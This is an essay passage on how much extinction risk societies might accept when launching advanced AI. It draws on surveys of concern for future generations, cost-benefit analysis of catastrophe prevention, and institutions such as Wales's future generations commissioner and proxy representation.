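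People care about averages as well as totals. In other experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred adding unhappy people to a miserable world if this raised average well-being, although prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 British people, in which 69% preferred a population of 2 million living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75 years. The larger population would live 24 times as many years in total. This suggests that an enormous number of descendants may not make people want humanity's survival much more, even if they welcome future lives.

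### How many generations ahead people look

People who want humanity to survive could care about only the next few generations or about people thousands of years away. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked about 500 Americans to place the present generation and each of the next 50 in one of four categories, ranging from the inner circle of their moral concern to outside it. They defined a generation as everyone born in a 25-year period. On average, concern reached zero at the 28th generation, about 700 years from now. Participants said, on average, that society should consider 17 generations when making collective decisions and 16 when making laws.

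An earlier round of questions produced shorter horizons. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 3,876 Americans for *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*. The title refers to a principle associated with the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy, that people should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation. The average answers were about 11 generations for collective decisions and 9 for government decisions. The questions were nearly the same in both papers, but one limited answers to 0–50 and the other let people enter any number. The samples also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the answer scale.

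Concern stops at these horizons, but the limit on extinction risk depends mainly on how strong that concern is before then. The next table assumes that every later generation has 3.3 billion people, based on the 132 million births a year that Law, Young and Syropoulos cite for 2024. It also assumes that each of these people lives for 80 years and that AI makes their lives neither better nor worse. V₀ is still 1 and V₁ is still 3, and the 8 billion living people have an average of 40 years left.

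| Weight that living people give to later generations | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Half for the next generation, a quarter for the one after, then none | 55% |
| Halves with every generation, without end | 52% |
| Falls steadily from nearly full weight to zero at the 28th generation | 14% |
| Full weight for 28 generations | 8% |
| Full weight for a million years | 0.006% |

If concern halves with each generation, everyone born after the first two generations lowers the limit by only three percentage points, so most of the effect comes from the children and grandchildren of people now alive. If concern fades slowly over 28 generations, distant people matter much more. We can't determine from the surveys which is closer to the truth, because a person who gives the 20th generation a tiny amount of concern and one who gives it nearly full concern both have a horizon beyond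 20 generations. People who say that a government should keep 16 generations in mind also may not be willing to give up years of their own lives so that those generations can exist.

People are also more divided than the averages show. Law, Young and Syropoulos found a standard deviation of 21 on a scale from 0 to 50 with an average of 28. The maximum possible with that average is about 25, so many answers must have been near one end or the other. Law and colleagues report from earlier research that 20% to 25% of people have very high concern for future people that doesn't decline with distance in time.

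This minority's effect on society's limit depends as much on how we aggregate preferences as on how many altruists there are. Suppose that 20% of living people give full weight to a million years of future generations and the other 80% give none. If we add up everyone's utilities, measured in years of well-being, the minority's concern is so large that society's limit falls to 0.03%. If we instead rescale each person's utilities so that extinction is 0 and successful AI is 1, the minority's utility without AI is almost 1, the majority's is one third, and society's limit is 53%. A majority vote would give the majority's limit of 67%.

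### From concern to decisions

People can support humanity's survival in principle and still reject measures meant to secure it. In *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,619 people in three rich countries (Japan, France and the United States) and four emerging economies (India, China, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) to rate twelve principles for dealing with future generations. Participants in all seven countries consistently gave high ratings to principles about avoiding harm and keeping the world habitable, but support for principles about sharing benefits fairly between generations varied much more.

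The same people then considered three policies, including a ban on developing risky technologies such as AI, and chose the principles that would persuade them if a government used them to defend each policy. For the technology ban, appeals to survival persuaded more people than appeals to fairness. But many of those who found no principle persuasive had earlier rated the principles highly, and their explanations often mentioned the tax increases or bans. Hiromitsu and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is often the policy rather than a lack of concern. When preferences are aggregated, however, a dislike of bans counts as well as a wish for humanity to survive, and only a question that made people trade one against the other would show which is stronger.

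Parents and older people gave the principles higher ratings overall. This fits the idea that much of people's concern for the future begins with their own families, although the survey didn't ask respondents to choose between their own descendants and other people's.

Closer concerns also seem to move people more than extinction does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for messages that get people to act, because they want to build public pressure for regulation. But people who care a great deal about extinction may still not act on a message about it if they find it implausible or too frightening to think about. When Schubert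 and colleagues asked 183 Americans directly, participants tended to say that funding work against extinction was more important than funding areas such as education and health care.

Even people who only want to prevent extinction may choose badly between ways of doing it. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three independent risks, with the aim of avoiding all three catastrophes. Humanity survives only if it avoids all three, so its chance of survival is the product of the chances of avoiding each one.

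As a result, the smaller of two improvements can be the better choice. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%. The smaller improvement is better because it more than doubles the chance of surviving the first risk, while the larger one only doubles the chance of surviving the second. In general, money does the most good where it raises the chance of survival by the largest proportion.

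Participants gave more money to risks that responded well to spending, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to risks that humanity was unlikely to survive. Describing the projects in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help, and neither did telling participants by how much each project could multiply the chance of survival. These results include only participants who passed an attention check, which between a third and three-fifths failed, depending on the version.

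Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on the total risk, so that they don't have to combine the probabilities themselves. The same advice applies to measuring preferences about AI. Harsanyi's theorem uses people's preferences over whole lotteries, and their support for individual safety measures may be a poor guide to the total risk they would accept.

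### A weight that living people can change

If living people came to care more about later generations, the limit would fall, and there is some evidence that a short exercise can increase this concern. In the last of their five studies, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues used an exercise that drew attention to how people are connected across time. It increased both participants' concern for future people and the number of generations they included. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) also found that people who agreed more with longtermism were more concerned about threats of extinction, even when they imagined extinction happening in the distant future.

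Concern could also fall, or have less effect than it should, because people don't realise that others share it. Law, Young and Syropoulos asked a second group of about 500 Americans to guess how the average American would answer their questions. The guesses were too low on all three questions, including 21 generations instead of 28 for moral concern and 13 instead of 17 for collective decisions. A government that relied on what citizens believe about one another would therefore underestimate the weight they give to the future.

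Better surveys could correct that mistake. ORI's *The End of the World*, a project with US government funding that runs until 2028, is using nationally representative surveys and experiments to study how people respond to extinction and to the catastrophes that might cause it. According to the project description, some people may be indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. If so, an accurate survey could either raise or lower the limit.

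But no survey can measure what possible people have at stake. Suppose a society asks its members the plain question from Schubert and colleagues, concludes that the loss of the future is worth 0.3 on the earlier scale, and sets its limit at 61%. After a public campaign about how good the future could be, it asks again, gets a figure of 2, and lowers the limit to 40%. If people learned something true from the campaign that they hadn't considered, the second limit reflects their preferences better. Yet the number of people whose births depend on the decision, and how well they would live, were the same both times.

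## Whether governments should go beyond living people's preferences

Even if extinction would be much worse than living people think, a government might not be entitled to act on that view against their wishes. A person can believe, for example, that the rich ought to give away half their income but still oppose a tax that would take it from them.

### The price of a longtermist policy

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* they argue in detail that governments should stay close to what citizens want. They argue that the best-known longtermist argument would justify too much sacrifice. If future generations never existing would be an overwhelming loss, then almost any sacrifice by living people is worth making for even a tiny cut in the risk. Governments following this argument would pay scientists large salaries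 to stay out of slightly dangerous research, build sealed colonies underground and train the residents to restart civilisation. To fund this, they would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, parks, the arts and much medical care.

Shulman and Thornley call a policy that goes beyond living people's preferences democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. They think there are also moral objections to imposing such a policy, but they argue mainly that it would fail because voters would soon remove a government that tried it.

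Longtermists can avoid the overshoot by accepting limits on what a government may demand. Someone who thinks foreigners' lives matter as much as anyone's can still deny that a state may impoverish its citizens to help foreigners, and the same limit could apply to helping future people. But a finance ministry can't use such a limit to work out how much safety a billion dollars has to buy before the spending is worthwhile, whereas it can use cost-benefit analysis to do so.

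### What cost-benefit analysis already supports

Government agencies value safety by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation uses $11.8 million as its main figure for preventing one death, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

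Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the combined risk is spread evenly over the century, it comes to 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

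They propose a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how they value that cut.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
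| Fall in each American's risk of death (at least 5 in 9 people die in a catastrophe) | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Share of that value for Americans already alive (about 80% of the life-years saved) | $517 billion |

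So the package is worth its cost even if only living Americans count. The inputs are conservative because they combine the lowest value of a life with the highest discount rate. With the main value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. On the cautious inputs, the package has to cut the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, or 4% of the total, for living Americans to break even. Jones's model of spending on AI safety assumes a much smaller effect, with $400 billion cutting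 the risk by about 0.005 percentage points.

The case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it can draw on evidence from past pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, but the AI share of the package is at most about $10 billion. The benefits would cover that cost if the AI work cut the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points.

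### How much more a longtermist would get

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent collapse, by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. One reason is that both policies would start with many of the same measures, such as AI safety research and pandemic prevention, which longtermists prioritize and which are also cheap ways to save living people.

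The other reason is that each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts an outbreak this decade, and a 10% chance that an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, which makes the overall risk 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but with one in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point. Governments would adopt measures that fail the cost-benefit test after many that pass it, when there is less risk left to remove.

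The remaining reduction in risk may be small, but a longtermist can accept all of Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic and still want the government to go further. If MacAskill's 50 million billion future lives are at stake, reducing the risk by a quarter of a percentage point would save 125 trillion lives in expectation.

They argue that longtermists should commit themselves not to ask governments, in public or in private, to go beyond what citizens would pay for. They think longtermists have a moral reason to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. They also think that if people suspect longtermists in office would sacrifice them for the distant future, they will keep longtermists out, and nobody will push for the measures that benefit everyone. Few people campaign against catastrophes out of self-interest, because a campaigner bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit.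 Longtermists are willing to do that work, so a credible commitment to respect citizens' limits leaves both sides better off than they are now.

### Paying for other people's future

Some measures, such as refuges stocked to survive a global disaster, would save too few living people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the survivors might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would justify funding refuges by also counting citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people would give up to uphold their moral commitments. If 330 million Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough for extensive refuges.

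American agencies have done something similar. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered how much people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for wheelchair users to be able to get in.

Economists sometimes object that altruism should be left out when adding up people's preferences. If I care about you, I care about your taxes as well as your benefits, so counting only my pleasure at your benefits would lead to too much spending. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't have to pay for the refuges. That is true if today's taxpayers fund them, but not if the government borrows the money. A second objection is that charities could build refuges instead. Shulman and Thornley have a better reply to this one, which is that many people would contribute only if they knew that others had to contribute too.

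Altruistic willingness to pay is the amount living people would pay out of concern for future generations, so a government that counts it is still following living people's preferences. Longtermists may try to raise that amount by persuading people, and the surveys suggest they could, but they have to accept whatever amount results.

### Convergence on spending, conflict over launching

Deciding whether to launch a risky AI is a different problem from deciding how much to spend on safety, because the AI might also give living people much longer lives. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching raises their life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97%. But he notes that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal valuation.

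In the earlier example, AI triples living people's well-being and leaves 40 billion future lives no better or worse. The highest acceptable extinction risk is 66.7% if only living people count and 15% if everyone counts equally, so at a 30% risk, launching is justified only on the first valuation. The argument from diminishing returns doesn't resolve this conflict, because a launch is not a series of small purchases that a government can stop when they become poor value. Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation among the burdens of a longtermist policy, since it could deprive people of cures and longer lives, and with AI this may be the largest burden.

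Faster safety research would narrow the disagreement. If safety work halved an initial 50% risk each year, living people in Bostrom's model would wait about four years and launch at a 3% risk, compared with 32% under slower progress. Someone concerned only with a billion-year future would still wait about 28 years. Safety spending that passes the cost-benefit test could therefore do a great deal of good and still leave the two sides far apart on when to launch.

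A longtermist may also accept more risk than living people would. Suppose AI would make living people only 10% better off but triple the well-being of the 40 billion who come later. Living people would then accept a 9% risk of extinction, and a longtermist would accept 65%. A government that went beyond its citizens' preferences might risk their lives for the sake of their descendants, which seems much harder to justify than making them wait for a benefit.

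Altruistic willingness to pay makes little difference to such a choice. Suppose the refuges cut the yearly risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and each person would pay at most $5 for them. Each person then values humanity's survival, beyond their own, at about $50,000, compared with $7 million for their own life. Including this value lowers the first limit from 66.7% to 66.5%. People's altruism is enough to fund refuges, which are cheap, but not enough to make them give up a much longer life.

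Cost-benefit analysis is also poorly suited to a gamble this large. Agencies derive the value of a life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and someone who would accept $700 to run a risk of that size would not necessarily accept $2.1 million to run a 30% risk of death. Voters might well reject a 30% risk even if the analysis recommended it. Shulman and Thornley can treat cost-benefit analysis and democratic acceptability as supporting the same policies when deciding how much to spend on vaccines, but the two could conflict over a launch, and a government would then have to choose between them.

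Longtermists give up a little and gain a lot by keeping the proposed promise on spending. If they kept the same promise over an AI launch, they might have to accept a large chance of losing nearly everything they value.

### The living as trustees

An older idea is that living people hold power partly on behalf of those who come after them. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, says that democracies suffer from "presentism", a bias in their laws towards people alive now. As a remedy, he proposes that each generation act as trustee of the democratic process, so that later citizens keep competent control over their own collective decisions.

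This has the advantage that the trustees don't need to guess what later citizens will want. It clearly forbids launching an AI that would leave people alive but permanently powerless. It is less clear whether it forbids causing extinction, because a generation that leaves no successors hasn't taken control away from any later citizen. A trustee might reply that extinction ends the process itself, but then the duty is to preserve an institution rather than to protect the people who would have used it. This is similar to Frick's view that we have reason to preserve humanity.

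Wales has put a form of trusteeship into law. A 2015 act now requires 55 public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, explains that a commissioner serves for seven years with a general duty to guard future generations' interests. The commissioner can advise, do research and make recommendations, but the strongest power is to formally review how a public body is taking the future into account. The first commissioner used this power twice, to review public purchasing and the Welsh Government's own handling of the act. The second had not yet used it when Minnis wrote.

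A parliamentary inquiry into the act's first ten years, the Senedd's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), heard repeated complaints about its "lack of teeth". The commissioner, Derek Walker, told the inquiry that public bodies must respond to the recommendations of a review but don't have to carry them out. He also depends on ministers for his budget, including the money he uses to review them. The committee recommended considering whether to let the commissioner start legal challenges, but it didn't want to turn him into a regulator.

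Guardians with stronger powers have not lasted. Witnesses told the Senedd committee that Israel's commissioner could delay legislation, and that the post ended after a single term. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and from Hungary, whose commissioner lasted from 2008 to 2012, that offices with a veto or similar power are at present too partisan to survive a change of government. Three countries are not much evidence, but they fit Shulman and Thornley's prediction about policies that go further than the public supports.

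John and MacAskill therefore begin with milder reforms:

- Independent research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies.
- Futures assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would serve for about two years and advise on behalf of future generations.
- Posterity impact statements would make legislators publish the long-term effects of their bills, and perhaps pay an insurance premium against the expected damage.

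One proposal for the more distant future is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations, with members chosen largely by lot. Both houses would have to approve a bill. The effect on AI risk would depend on what the law permits by default. Suppose the lower house applies living people's extinction risk limit of 66.7% and the upper house applies 15%. If launching requires a new law, both houses have to agree to permit it, so the limit is 15%. If anyone may launch unless a new law forbids it, both houses have to agree on the ban, so launches remain legal up to a risk of 66.7%.

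The members' incentives are also a problem. John and MacAskill would set members' pensions decades later, according to how well their decisions had turned out. This is a clever way to hold members responsible for most policies, such as a badly built dam, but it fails for extinction risk. A member who approved a 30% risk of extinction would collect a good pension if humanity survived, and could not be penalized through the pension if everyone died. A better scheme would judge members by the risk they took at the time instead of the result.

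### How a proxy would vote

Suppose a parliament appoints a proxy to vote for future people on whether to launch an AI with a 30% risk of extinction. The proxy first needs to know whom they represent. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* sorts future people into those who will exist whatever we decide, those who will exist because of what we decide, and those who would have existed if we had decided otherwise.

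A proxy for people who will exist whatever happens has nobody to represent if extinction would come soon, and should abstain.

A proxy who instead tries to avoid complaints from the people who do come to exist has no reason to vote either way. Tännsjö observes that if humanity ends, nobody is left to protest, and if it continues, people with good lives owe those lives to our decision. Only people with miserable lives would be likely to protest. So this proxy might oppose an AI that threatened to cause widespread suffering, but could cite no complaint against one that threatened extinction. Tännsjö accepts a similar conclusion even about nuclear waste, although he believes careless storage would be wrong for other reasons.

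The third kind of proxy counts existence itself as a benefit. In the earlier example of people born in later centuries, the highest risk this proxy would accept could be 5% or 50%, depending on the utility assigned to never being born. At a 30% risk, the proxy could therefore vote either way, and no constituent can tell the proxy which utility is right.

The proxy's vote and the number of votes it gets therefore both depend on a theory of population ethics that somebody has to choose in advance. With one vote for each expected person, proxies for 40 billion future people would outvote 8 billion living people by five to one on every issue. Tännsjö thinks giving people influence in proportion to their stakes fits the aggregation of interests better, but we can't measure a possible person's stake without deciding what existence is worth. A fixed share of seats avoids this calculation, but nothing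 about future people's interests determines whether the share should be a tenth or a half.

### Who authorised the proxy

Tännsjö objects that the word "representation" is misleading when applied to future people, because they can't dismiss a representative who serves them badly, as voters can. A proxy who claimed to speak for billions of future people could defend almost any policy, and none of them could contradict the proxy.

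We accept some proxies who were not chosen by the people they represent. Courts appoint guardians for small children, and trustees manage money for descendants not yet born. But a court can check whether a guardian has fed and housed the child, and the child can complain later. A proxy whose vote helped cause extinction would never face a complaint from the people it represented.

Another defence is that living people can authorise the proxy themselves. The Welsh commissioner's authority comes from an act passed by an elected parliament, which can amend or repeal it. This answers the charge that the commissioner usurps power, but it also means that the commissioner can go beyond living people's preferences only as far as they allow. In effect, citizens promise to restrain themselves later, when a short-term benefit might tempt them.

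Tännsjö suggests a different role for living voters, since democracy can be a way of finding the right answer to a question as well as a way of adding up interests. Only living people would vote, but they would consider more than their own interests. If the ballot asked how much risk society may rightly run, a citizen who would personally accept a 60% risk for the chance of a very long life might still vote for a limit of 5%.

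The case for trusting the result comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If 1,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about a 74% chance of being right, and larger groups do better. If each has only a 49% chance, the majority's chance falls to 26%. Many people don't think about later generations until someone prompts them, and adding more voters can't correct a mistake that most of them share. A futures assembly might do better, because its members would have two years to hear from experts and argue with one another. But under John and MacAskill's proposal its advice would not bind the government, which could launch anyway if it accepted the political consequences.
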